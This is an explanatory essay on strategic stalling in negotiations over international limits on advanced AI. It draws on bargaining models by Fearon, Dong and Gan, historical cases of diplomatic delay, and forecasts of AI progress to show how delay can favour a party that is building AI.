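# Strategic stalling in international negotiations over limits on advanced AI, and how to prevent it

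## What is strategic stalling, and how does it differ from slow negotiation?

Strategic stalling means deliberately prolonging a negotiation to gain from the delay itself. In talks on weapons or dangerous technology, the gain is often time to keep building. Suppose two governments announce that a treaty limiting AI training is nearly done, with only a few clauses on inspections left open. A year later, officials on both sides still describe it as nearly done and the same clauses remain open, but each country now has AI systems well beyond the ones its diplomats had in mind when they drafted the treaty.

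One of the two governments may have wanted this result, or both may have negotiated in earnest and got stuck on a hard problem. The two cases look much alike from outside, but they call for different remedies. A deadline with penalties may push a stalling government to act, but it could wreck talks between governments that need another six months to work out how inspectors can examine a data centre.

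### Outside options and the zone of possible agreement

A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no agreement. The best such alternative is called its BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a term that Roger Fisher and William Ury popularised in *Getting to Yes*. A sensible party accepts only terms that beat its outside option. The zone of possible agreement is the range of terms that do so for every party, and it can be empty. The idea of comparing terms with no agreement is older than the term BATNA, and Iklé and Leites (1961), in *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities*, used "Minimum Disposition" for the least favourable terms that a side would still prefer to no agreement.

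In a made-up example, two countries are negotiating a cap on the largest permitted training run, in arbitrary units of computing power. Country A would rather have no treaty than a cap above 100, because a looser one would not protect it. Country B would rather have no treaty than a cap below 60, because a tighter one would cripple its industry. Both would accept any cap from 60 to 100, which is the zone. If B comes to expect that new data centres will greatly strengthen its position within a year, it may reject any cap below 120. No cap would then satisfy both countries, even though neither has changed its stated position.

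A party's outside option can change with time, so the party may prefer to wait for it to improve. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, objects to the habit of picturing the outside option as walking away. If time strengthens one side and weakens the other, the best alternative to signing for the side that gains may be to keep negotiating with the same counterpart and keep saying no. He distinguishes a "tactical no", which aims at a better offer; a "no to re-set", during which a party improves its own position away from the table or worsens the other's; and a "final no". A staller typically means the no to re-set but presents it as a tactical no.

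*False Negotiations* (Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv, 2013) uses the term false negotiator for a party that negotiates while intending not to agree within the present talks. In the paper's account, such a party must expect waiting to be better than any deal it could realistically get now, and waiting inside the talks to be better than waiting outside them. The paper gives the example of a company that faces a demanding regulator whose term is about to end. The company wants to deal with the successor, but it keeps talking because the present regulator may turn to a competitor if it walks out. A state that walks out might face sanctions, or a rival that stops limiting its own AI development. A party can also change its mind during the talks. A sincere negotiator may find that delay suits it, and a false one may receive an offer it prefers to waiting.

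### Gains that do not depend on a deal

Fred Iklé developed the wider idea in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), a study of Cold War diplomacy. He defined negotiation as a process in which parties put forward explicit proposals "ostensibly" to reach agreement, a wording that allows for parties with other purposes. *Negotiation in International Relations* (García Iragorri, 2003) summarises the book as giving five reasons why governments negotiate: to extend an existing arrangement, to normalise relations after a conflict, to redistribute something in their own favour, to create a new arrangement, or to obtain what Iklé called side effects, which are gains from the talks themselves whether or not they end in a deal. His list of side effects includes keeping in contact, substituting talk for violence, gathering intelligence, deceiving the opponent, making propaganda and influencing third parties.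 He thought most governments pursued a mixture of purposes.

Benefiting from the side effects of negotiations is not a sign of bad faith. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials valued talks with Beijing on AI safety for the insight they offer into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government can want both that insight and a treaty. A side effect gives it a reason to stall only if signing would end that side effect. Inspections under a treaty might yield more information than the talks did, so intelligence alone is a weak reason to avoid one. The freedom to build without limits is a much stronger reason, because a treaty would end it.

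The political scientist Eric Min, whose *Words of War* is about wartime negotiation, argues that many side effects of negotiating involve stalling for time. Exchanging and revising proposals takes time whatever the parties intend, and each can use that time for something else. A government can also use delay to influence its own allies. In the 1970s several NATO governments wanted to cut their conventional forces, and Washington feared that it would have to make up the difference. It proposed that the allies instead negotiate joint reductions with the Warsaw Pact. By Min's account, both Washington and Moscow encouraged these talks intending them to languish, and NATO members largely kept up their military spending while the talks lasted.

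### What a treaty on advanced AI could limit

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and those that developers are building to surpass them. Proposals for limiting it differ in what inspectors would count or test. The most detailed ones start with the computing power used to train a system, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models that anyone can download, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

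A cap on training is hard to police without control over data centres, so the same draft would forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, because these produce stronger systems with the same amount of computing.

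A capability threshold applies a limit once a system can do some specified thing, such as help design a biological weapon or carry out AI research on its own. It tracks the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but developers can test for a capability only after they have trained at least part of the system. Limits on deployment restrict use but not training. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes one such understanding, from November 2026. Governments may find the narrower kinds of limit easier to agree on. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) calls a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports a proposed notification system for AI incidents.

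### Where delay can enter

Before governments can negotiate, they have to agree to do so and settle the subject and the rules. Diplomats call this stage talks about talks, and it can last for decades. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, so any of its 65 member states can block a decision. It finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in August 1996. Since then, its members have agreed on a programme of work only in 1998 and 2009, according to *Conference on Disarmament (CD)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In a 2022 decision, which appears in *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026), they recognised a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations.

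The Conference on Disarmament continues to meet despite its deadlock. It reported 29 formal plenary meetings for 2025, along with subsidiary bodies that discussed their "possible future work" (Conference on Disarmament, 2025). NTI attributes the deadlock to poor relations between the main powers, rival priorities, and attempts to make progress on one subject conditional on progress on another. A state that insists on treating its own subject first has a real disagreement with the others, but its insistence also spares it from treaties it would dislike, and the two motives can't be distinguished from the record of meetings. Talks on newer technologies run into similar trouble. The Arms Control Association reported that the United Nations Disarmament Commission failed to reach consensus in 2026, with emerging technologies among the points in dispute. In 2025, the United States had raised no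 apparent objection to having them on the agenda.

Agreement in principle comes after talks about talks. Leaders can announce it immediately and take credit for it, leaving the hard part to officials. The Trump–Xi understanding on military AI is at this stage. As Udinmwen noted, neither side has explained how it will work.

Officials then produce a draft, called a rolling text, and revise it from session to session, leaving the disputed passages open. The draft can be nearly complete by word count and still lack its most important terms, such as the number in the training cap or the right of inspectors to enter a military data centre. In AI talks, delay can also make agreed terms outdated. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data steadily raise what a developer can get out of a given amount of computing. A cap that looked strict when the talks opened may permit dangerous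 systems a year later, which gives any party a legitimate reason, or a pretext, to reopen the number.

Once the parties settle the text, they adopt it and then sign it. The treaty glossary of DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines adoption as the formal act that establishes a treaty's form and content. Under the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, a signature subject to ratification does not yet bind the state to the treaty. It does oblige the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty is general, so it is open to argument how much a government could build in the meantime without breaching it.

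Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty, and it often requires a vote in parliament. Trade agreements show how long this stage can take. *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* (2025), a chart by the American investment firm Apollo, puts the average American trade deal at 18 months from launch to signature and 45 months from launch to implementation, so more than half of the time comes after signing. Hulse's *Economic Partnership Agreements* (2016) reports that only two of seven African, Caribbean and Pacific regions had signed, ratified and begun to carry out their trade agreements with the European Union by October 2016.

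A treaty may not enter into force, or become binding, even after most signatories ratify it. Entry into force usually requires a set number of ratifications, and sometimes those of particular states. The nuclear test ban that the Geneva negotiators finished in 1996 has never entered into force because some of the required states have not ratified it.

The most important stage of an AI treaty is the last, when inspectors are at work. Under Scher and colleagues' scheme, intelligence and police agencies would first have to find existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. A government could sign and ratify the treaty, then delay the inventory of its chips.

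### Ordinary reasons for slow talks

Most of these delays also occur when nobody is stalling. Trade talks give a rough idea of normal speed, since neither side is building weapons during them. The economists Christoph Moser and Andrew Rose, in VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long*, examined 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that talks took 28 months on average, with wide variation. Talks took longer when they involved more countries, especially countries from different regions. World trade rounds also took longer as membership grew, from 8 months with 19 members in the 1947 round to 91 months with 125 members in the round that opened in 1986.

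By that measure, a treaty between two governments ought to go quickly. PoliticsHome's *Negotiating trade deals doesn’t have to take this long* argues that political will matters far more than anything else, and cites a Japan–UK agreement that took three months and a North American one that took thirteen. Those negotiators, however, could draw on standard terms tested in many earlier treaties, which AI negotiators lack. Inspectors would have to tell whether a hall full of chips is running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues hope engineers will perfect tamper-resistant devices on the chips. Until then, they expect inspectors to need continuous physical access, which they concede could leak sensitive information. A government that resists such access may want time to build AI, but it may just as well fear espionage.

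Domestic politics slows talks too. Min describes how leaders who open negotiations can look weak at home and upset groups whose support they need. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an AI treaty would have further drawbacks, including losses for industry and financial markets and the surrender of the American lead. A negotiator who must win over a legislature, a defence ministry and several very large companies will move slowly and may have to take back a concession.

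Talks can also fail because the zone of possible agreement is empty, meaning that no deal is acceptable to every party. Such a failure is not evidence of bad faith. Min defines sincerity by what the parties intend, whatever the outcome, and both sincere and insincere talks failed during the Russo-Polish War of 1919–20. In July 1919 the two governments' envoys discussed peace without reaching a final agreement, but arranged to meet again in secret the next month, which suggests that they wanted a compromise. In August 1920 they met in Minsk as the battle for Warsaw was beginning. This time both sides were stalling until they could see how the battle would end, so each proposed conditions that it expected the other to reject, and the talks collapsed within a week.

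Because intentions are hard to prove, American labour law judges conduct instead. The National Labor Relations Act requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith, and its rules forbid them to refuse to meet at reasonable times, withhold relevant information, create an impasse over irrelevant topics or decline to sign a completed agreement. Min observes that far fewer such tools exist between states.

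## When does a party gain by dragging out talks?

Intentions are hard to prove, but we can often work out who would gain from a delay. Fearon (1998) explains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* why two governments that both want an agreement may still hold out for years. In *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, Dong (2023) adds the case of a government that uses the time to grow stronger, and asks how long its rival will tolerate the delay.

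### Holding out for better terms

In Fearon's model, two states bargain over which agreement to adopt and then enforce it. Enforcement is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains in the short run by cheating while the other complies, but both do better if both comply than if both cheat. A state complies because it expects the other to notice a violation and retaliate. This threat deters cheating more when inspectors catch violations quickly and when leaders care a lot about the future.

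Fearon argues that a long future makes a treaty easier to enforce but harder to reach, whereas earlier scholars had concluded that it favours cooperation. If the terms will last for thirty years, a slightly better clause brings thirty years of slightly better results, and the loss from waiting another year for it is small by comparison. Because both sides can see this, they both hold out for better terms.

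He treats the bargaining as a war of attrition. There are two possible agreements, each side prefers a different one, and each waits for the other to give in while both bear the cost of having no agreement. If the dispute doesn't end at once, the average wait is

D / [r × (1 + c1 + c2 − D)]

where D is the difference in value between the two agreements, c1 and c2 are each side's yearly losses without one, and r is the rate at which leaders discount the future. In Fearon's example, the better agreement is worth 20% more to a state than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. The average wait is then one year, and about 63% of disputes end within that time. If the discount rate falls to 2%, the average wait rises to five years. These figures describe the slowest outcome that the model permits, and in other outcomes one side gives in at the start.

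A state that loses less from having no agreement can hold out longer. Neither side knows exactly how much the other is losing, so a state can also hold out to show that waiting does it little harm. Holding out for these reasons is not stalling, because both sides would rather have their preferred terms today than later.

In the model, however, parties have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect that no agreement could be enforced. Fearon expects such governments to discuss how monitoring might work, sign vague agreements for political purposes, or not bargain at all. Serious bargaining over advanced AI might therefore not begin until inspectors can reliably check what a data centre is doing.

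Fearon uses the model to reinterpret the early Cold War. He thinks disagreement over terms mattered more than the problem of enforcement, although in the 1950s the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections for fear of spying and Washington argued that it could not enforce disarmament without them. Matthew Evangelista, another political scientist, had concluded that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could realistically get, which left no deal that both sides would accept. Fearon replies that President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, found the race costly but expected to outlast the other side. In June 1955 Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output" and that the United States should not give up its advantage for little in return.

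The memo is good evidence of how Dulles thought, but weaker evidence of the views of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who by Evangelista's account did not regard the arms race as costly. It also shows how holding out can turn into stalling. Dulles expected the American position to improve with time and, according to Fearon, backed the 1955 "Open Skies" plan for mutual aerial inspection to divert public and allied pressure for arms control while the United States was doing well in the race.

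### A rival that cannot see the cause of a delay

In Dong's model, a state is either "rising", meaning a delay would let it gain power, or "static", meaning a delay would change nothing. The state knows which it is, but its rival knows only the odds. The rival would rather fight now than face a much stronger opponent later.

The state first chooses whether to delay the talks. If it doesn't, an accident such as an illness, a slow bureaucracy or a crisis at home may still delay them, with probability α. The rival sees the delay but not its cause, and must either strike or wait. If it strikes, the war harms both sides. If it waits, the status quo continues for a while, and then the two settle on terms that match their strength by then. A rising state therefore gets a larger share than it would have without the delay.

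The rival's suspicion is the probability it assigns to facing a rising state. It strikes if that suspicion is above

[1 − w2 − q − δ(w1 − q)] / [δ(w1′ − w1)]

The disputed prize is worth 1, and q is the state's share under the status quo. War now would give the state w1 and the rival w2, while war after the rise would give the state w1′. Both sides put weight δ on the future. The top line is what the rival gains by waiting instead of fighting if the state is static, and the bottom line is what it loses by waiting if the state is rising. Dong illustrates the model with q = 0.30, w1 = 0.35, w2 = 0.50 and δ = 0.8. If the rise would lift the state's war payoff to 0.75, the rival strikes once it thinks the probability that the state is rising is above 50%. That threshold falls to 33% if the rise would lift the payoff to 0.95.

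Dong compares this with a case in which the rival can see why each delay happened. Deliberate delay then carries such a high risk of attack that a rising state gains nothing by it and can only hope that talks are delayed by accident. When the rival can't see the cause and starts with little suspicion, it waits, so the rising state always stalls and completes its rise without a war.

When the rival is moderately suspicious, the same uncertainty about the cause of a delay makes war more likely. The rival knows that a rising state would pass off stalling as an accident, so it strikes after any delay, even an accidental one. If α is 45% and the striking threshold is 50%, uncertainty protects the staller as long as the rival's initial suspicion is below 31%. Between 31% and 50%, uncertainty causes wars that would not have happened if the rival had known the cause of the delay. Some of these wars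 would be against static states whose delays were accidental.

### How fast suspicion grows

Stalling once is easier than stalling repeatedly. Suppose a rival initially sees a 20% chance that a state is rising, rising states always delay, and accidents delay 30% of rounds. Out of 100 such states, all 20 rising ones delay, and accidents delay 24 of the 80 static ones. After one delay, the rival's suspicion rises to 20 out of 44, or 45%. Only about seven static states are delayed a second time, so suspicion reaches 74% after the second delay and 90% after the third. If the rival strikes once its suspicion passes 50%, it tolerates the first delay and strikes after the second.

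The result depends heavily on how common accidents are. The table compares this case with one in which accidents delay 60% of rounds.

| Delays so far | Suspicion if accidents delay 30% of rounds | Suspicion if accidents delay 60% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 45% | 29% |
| Two | 74% | 41% |
| Three | 90% | 54% |

A staller is therefore safer in talks on a difficult subject, where sincere governments are often late too. AI talks are likely to be like this while inspection methods are unproven. The calculation also assumes that accidental delays are independent of one another. If a single unsolved problem, such as how to inspect a military data centre, holds up every round, the rival learns little from the third delay that it did not learn from the first.

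In Dong's longer version of the model, the rise takes an uncertain amount of time and the rival sees it when it happens, so each round without a visible change slightly reassures the rival. If a rising state has a 20% chance of completing its rise in each round, the figures of 45%, 74% and 90% fall to 40%, 64% and 83%. A rival in AI talks would get less of this reassurance, because a developer can keep its strongest system inside the laboratory.

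Suspicion grows with each delay unless accidental delays are very common, and at some point the rival strikes. The staller has less time if the rival expects a larger shift in power or was more suspicious to begin with. A party therefore gains from stalling only if it can finish growing stronger before the rival strikes.

### Russia in 1903 and China in 1915

Dong tests the argument on two negotiations in which the other side was slow to answer Japan. In August 1903 Japan and Russia began talks over Manchuria and Korea. Russia took 52 days to make its first counter-proposal and six weeks to make its second. Its officials attributed the delays to the tsar's holiday, the empress's illness, and the need to consult the viceroy at Port Arthur, Russia's base in southern Manchuria. Meanwhile the Trans-Siberian railway was making it easier to move troops east. The viceroy suggested prolonging the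 talks to gain time to reinforce Manchuria, and late in December the tsar said that time was on Russia's side.

Japan had reason to be suspicious from the start, because Russia had broken a promise to withdraw its troops from Manchuria and was establishing bases in northern Korea. By January 1904 Japan's leaders agreed that Russia was using the talks to build up its forces, and in February they went to war. Russia's delays had provoked the war before its forces were ready. Russia lost, and in the 1905 peace it gave up southern Manchuria and the southern half of the island of Sakhalin.

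In January 1915 Japan presented China with the Twenty-One Demands, which would have given Japan control over vital functions of the Chinese government. The Chinese foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, persuaded the Japanese to meet three times a week instead of daily, citing his health and his workload. He had his staff stretch the serving of tea and cigarettes to an hour of each three-hour session, and he said he had to consult the president before agreeing to anything of substance. Meanwhile, Chinese diplomats leaked the harshest demands to Britain and the United States. In early May both governments asked Japan to drop those demands, and it did.

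Japan could easily have used force in 1915, since the Western powers were busy with the First World War and had at first reacted mildly to its demands. Dong argues that Japan waited because it did not expect China to gain strength and believed China's excuses. Part of the Japanese army wanted to use force because of the delays, and Dong takes this as a sign that the government would have too if it had understood what China was doing. That is plausible, but it rests on what one faction wanted. The two cases fit the model well, but Dong chose them to illustrate it and calls for work on a larger set.

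### What happens after failed talks in wartime

Eric Min's *Words of War* draws on daily records he compiled of battles and negotiations in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Only about a quarter of the 189 rounds of talks ended a war. If the other rounds changed nothing, the fighting should have resumed much as before.

Min's *Words of War* tests this by comparing the 60 days before and the 60 days after each of 143 failed rounds of talks. The balance of recent battles shifted after talks by 0.225 on his index, a little under a third of its typical standard deviation within a war. The shift tended to favour the state that had been attacked. Battles were also about 30% less frequent during talks, and a lull helps the defender more because the attacker can prepare before the war, while the defender has to mobilise in a hurry. The effect was strongest after the first failed round. When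 Min repeated the test on randomly chosen periods with no talks, he found no such shift.

The side with more unused capacity seems to gain from delay, whichever side asked for the talks. In AI talks, that could be a country with plenty of electricity and chips that it has not yet put to use.

Min also finds in *Words of War* that outside pressure to negotiate produces more talks but fewer settlements. Warring states held talks on 11% of war days before 1945 and on 28% afterwards, when the United Nations and other bodies were pressing for peace. Third parties arranged 23% of the earlier rounds and 67% of the later ones. Talks that the warring states arranged themselves multiplied the odds of the war ending by 11.8, while talks arranged by outsiders multiplied them by only 2.8.

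Min argues that governments usually fear looking weak if they ask to talk, but that this risk falls when outsiders insist, so even a government with no wish to settle will turn up. Another possible explanation is that mediators choose the hardest wars. Min checked this for the period after 1945 and found that about half of outside interventions came in the first third of a war, and that they were no more common when the issues at stake were graver. These findings weaken the objection but don't remove it. A harder problem is that nobody can observe the parties' intentions across 189 rounds of talks, and some of the failed rounds were surely honest attempts to settle.

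In one of Min's cases, documents do show that a government negotiated to buy time. In April 1849 the forces of the new Roman Republic drove back a French army outside Rome. On 8 May the French president, Louis Napoleon, sent the diplomat Ferdinand Lesseps to negotiate, and on the same day he secretly promised his general reinforcements. Lesseps did not know that he was there to buy time. During a two-week truce the reinforcements arrived, the president's allies won a parliamentary election, and the Romans let French troops occupy hills overlooking the city, supposedly for the troops' health. Lesseps signed a treaty on 31 May, but his government repudiated it and began a siege three days later. The Republic surrendered within about a month. France would probably have won anyway, as Min concedes, but the talks made its victory easier.

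### Gains other than military strength

The talks also helped Louis Napoleon politically by quietening opposition to the war before the vote. Governments can have several such reasons for prolonging talks, and some apply even when their power is not growing.

One reason to drag out talks is to fend off sanctions or blame. Other governments hesitate to punish a state that is negotiating, because punishment might give it an excuse to leave. Israel used diplomacy to shift blame during its 1948–49 war with the Arab states, according to *Words of War*. It helped draft a Security Council resolution that called for a return to earlier lines and a negotiated peace, correctly expecting the Arab states to reject it. Israel then kept advancing in the Negev desert with fewer objections from abroad. In *Could a U.S. Peace Initiative Backfire in Ukraine* (2025), Min warned that American pressure for talks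 was likely to help Moscow shift blame for the war to Ukraine and regroup its forces.

A government may also drag out talks to postpone regulation at home. If it dislikes a proposed AI law, it can tell its parliament that adopting limits now would give away something its negotiators could trade for limits on a rival. The United States used a similar argument to head off defence cuts by its NATO allies in the 1970s. David McGaffey, a former American diplomat whom Min quotes, said that presidents under pressure to act had sometimes opened talks and, in some cases, made clear to their negotiators that they were not to reach a conclusion.

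A party can also use talks to divide a coalition. In 1915 China set Britain against its ally Japan by leaking Japan's Twenty-One Demands while negotiations over them continued. A country under export controls on AI chips could try something similar by offering different terms to each government that maintains the controls.

These motives complicate Dong's model, in which a static state never stalls. Dong suggests relaxing that assumption in future work. If static states also stall to avoid sanctions or domestic laws, a delay is weaker evidence that a state is gaining power, as it is when accidents are common. A rival that correctly suspects stalling might then wrongly infer a secret build-up.

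### When both sides are building

Only one state can rise in Dong's model. But the United States and China are both developing advanced AI, and each could expect the same delay to strengthen it relative to the other. Both might then stall, and neither would have much reason to press for an answer. At least one of them would be wrong, but it might not find out until the talks were over.

The model also limits the rival to striking or waiting. In AI talks it could tighten export controls, speed up its own programme, or follow a preset rule for leaving the talks. These would harm the rival much less than a war, so it should be willing to use them on weaker suspicion. In Dong's illustration, raising the rival's payoff from acting from 0.50 to 0.55 lowers the level of suspicion at which it acts from 50% to 34%, so it would act after the first delay in the example above. However, war in the model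 also stops the other side's rise. Export controls might slow an AI developer's rise, while walking out would leave it free to continue.

A related gap in Fearon's model is that it assumes a victim of cheating can retaliate afterwards. Fearon notes that this may fail in a civil war, because the faction that gains power can cripple its opponents with a single breach. Breaking limits on advanced AI could have the same effect if the first side to cheat gained a decisive lead. The threat of retaliation would then be too weak to enforce a treaty, and each side would have reason to treat the talks as a formality. How serious this problem is depends on how much stronger a developer can become in a few months, which depends partly on how fast its computing power grows.

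## How much does a month of delay matter for AI?

If computing power for AI doubles every six months, a developer gains about 12% more of it for each month that limits are delayed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) assumes this rate in a model of how long two rival governments could keep up a joint pause in AI development. How much the extra computing power matters depends on how close AI is to doing AI research by itself, and well-informed people's estimates of when it will get there differ by more than a decade.

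### How long an AI treaty might take

Governments have never concluded a treaty that limits the training of advanced AI, so estimates of how long one would take have to draw on treaties about other things. In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long it would take to reach an agreement under which the United States and China would regulate large training runs. Guest's forecast was that the agreement would be signed about four years after officials and the public in both countries became alarmed enough for serious talks, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. Guest expected the talks to begin within months of that alarm. The forecast is old, but it is based on five groups of earlier agreements.

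| Group of agreements | Weight | Average time to agree (years) |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian strategic arms treaties | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Those of them that concerned security and came from a great power's proposal | 30% | 3.2 |

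The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest lowered it to four because leaders who feared a catastrophe would hurry. Without the inspection agreements that countries without nuclear weapons make with the IAEA, the average would be 3.3 years. Like an AI treaty, these agreements let in foreign inspectors, but few of the governments that signed them were in a hurry. Guest acknowledged that the groups also overlap, which makes the spread of outcomes look narrower than it is.

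Guest gave only a 40% chance that the two countries would negotiate seriously even if both were alarmed. Guest also gave a 70% chance that, within six months of signing, the treaty would be in force or governments would mostly be following it. That looks optimistic next to American trade deals, which take an average of 27 months from signature to implementation.

### What AI might do in the meantime

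A four-year negotiation that opened in December 2026 would end in December 2030. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect AI to be radically different by then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give AI a 35% to 65% chance of outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

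Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. Their dates had been moving earlier for months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for AI that automates coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Negotiators who set the pace of their talks at the start of 2026 would have had reason to revise it twice before the end of the year.

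In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems can speed up AI research many times over without more computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence that they can is too weak. His median date for full automation is 2040.

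Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that this slower adaptation will set the pace at which AI changes society. They add that AI does much better on tasks whose results are easy to check than on open-ended ones, and that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote in their tests. If they are right, a slow treaty could still arrive in time to shape how people use AI, though they do not claim it could arrive in time to stop developers from building dangerous systems.

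If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, a treaty signed in December 2030 would come about three years after AI took over AI research, and even a two-year negotiation would finish too late. An eight-year negotiation would finish several years before Erdil's median date. But Erdil's estimate still leaves a 20% chance that AI would overtake a negotiation of ordinary length, and Patel reports that neither man thought the difference between their probabilities was huge.

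### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

Gan's model is about a pause that two governments have already agreed on. It starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer working at full speed gets from the first point to the second in 18 months.

In the model, computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because quadrupling computing power only doubles research speed. One country leads and the other follows six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

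If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. It would need about 16 months if its own research stayed at its initial speed, but more computing power and better AI systems speed that research up.

Now suppose that both countries stop training stronger systems and keep their word, but go on installing chips. The gap between their AI systems stays the same. A follower that secretly resumes development in month 24 has the same AI system as when the pause began, but 16 times the computing power and four times the research capacity. It needs only 5.74 months to catch up, compared with 12 months at the start and 8.61 after a year. The leader's response window therefore shrinks even while both countries comply. This window is the time the leader has to discover the cheating and act on it, and it equals the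 follower's catch-up time less any time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

Whether the pause survives then depends on what each government stands to gain. Gan gives each of them 2.5 points if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other does not respond in time. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other side restarts, both race, and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%:

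3.2 × 0.68 + 1.0 × 0.32 ≈ 2.5

Inspectors who have 12 months to find a secret programme need only modest effort to reach the 32% chance of detection that deters cheating. With less time they have to search harder, which costs more. Neither government will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 points it gains from pausing instead of racing. At the assumed cost, that is enough to reach 32% if inspectors have at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this critical window in month 18.9, and after that each government would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

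A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs costs and benefits, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. If both governments spent their whole gain on monitoring on the first day, inspectors would still have only a 49% chance of finding a secret programme within 12 months.

### How far the dates move

The result depends heavily on the inputs, and Gan describes the dates as conditional on those inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last.

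| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
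| Follower gets 41% of its early progress from diffusion instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never holds |

For each month the leader would need to restart AI development, the agreement lasts about four months less. A government that had to pass a law or reassemble research teams before resuming could lose most of its safety margin.

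Halving the cost of monitoring lets the planned 36-month pause hold until month 31.8, when too little time remains for a cheat to catch up. Matched safety research, in which the follower does as much as the leader, makes the pause itself safer. In a simulation of the 36-month pause, it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 32%. Gan applies that cut to an assumed 10% risk under cooperation, which falls to 6.8%. Pausing is then worth more to both governments, so they are less tempted to cheat and willing to pay for more monitoring, and the critical window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months.

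These inputs are assumptions and judgments, not measurements of real governments. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and writes that no evidence guides the values that countries place on survival and control. The 18-month stretch, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project. The share of progress that comes from diffusion follows from those numbers. With the same 12-month catch-up time, a simplified version of the model would put the share at 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

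The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits out all 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The clock therefore matters if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because a government could use it to disable a rival's computers, but not if only finishing first counts.

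### What the same growth means for talks

While talks continue with no limits in force, both sides keep installing chips, as they would in a pause, but they also keep training stronger systems. The model does not cover this case, but its growth rates can be applied to it.

| Length of talks | Computing power at the end | Research capacity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.12 times | 1.06 times |
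| 18 months | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| Two years | 16 times | 4 times |
| Four years | 256 times | 16 times |

The average American trade deal takes eighteen months to reach signature, and Guest's central estimate for an AI treaty is four years. Chip factories and power grids probably could not keep up this rate of growth for four years. But even if computing power doubled only once a year, it would be 16 times as large after four years.

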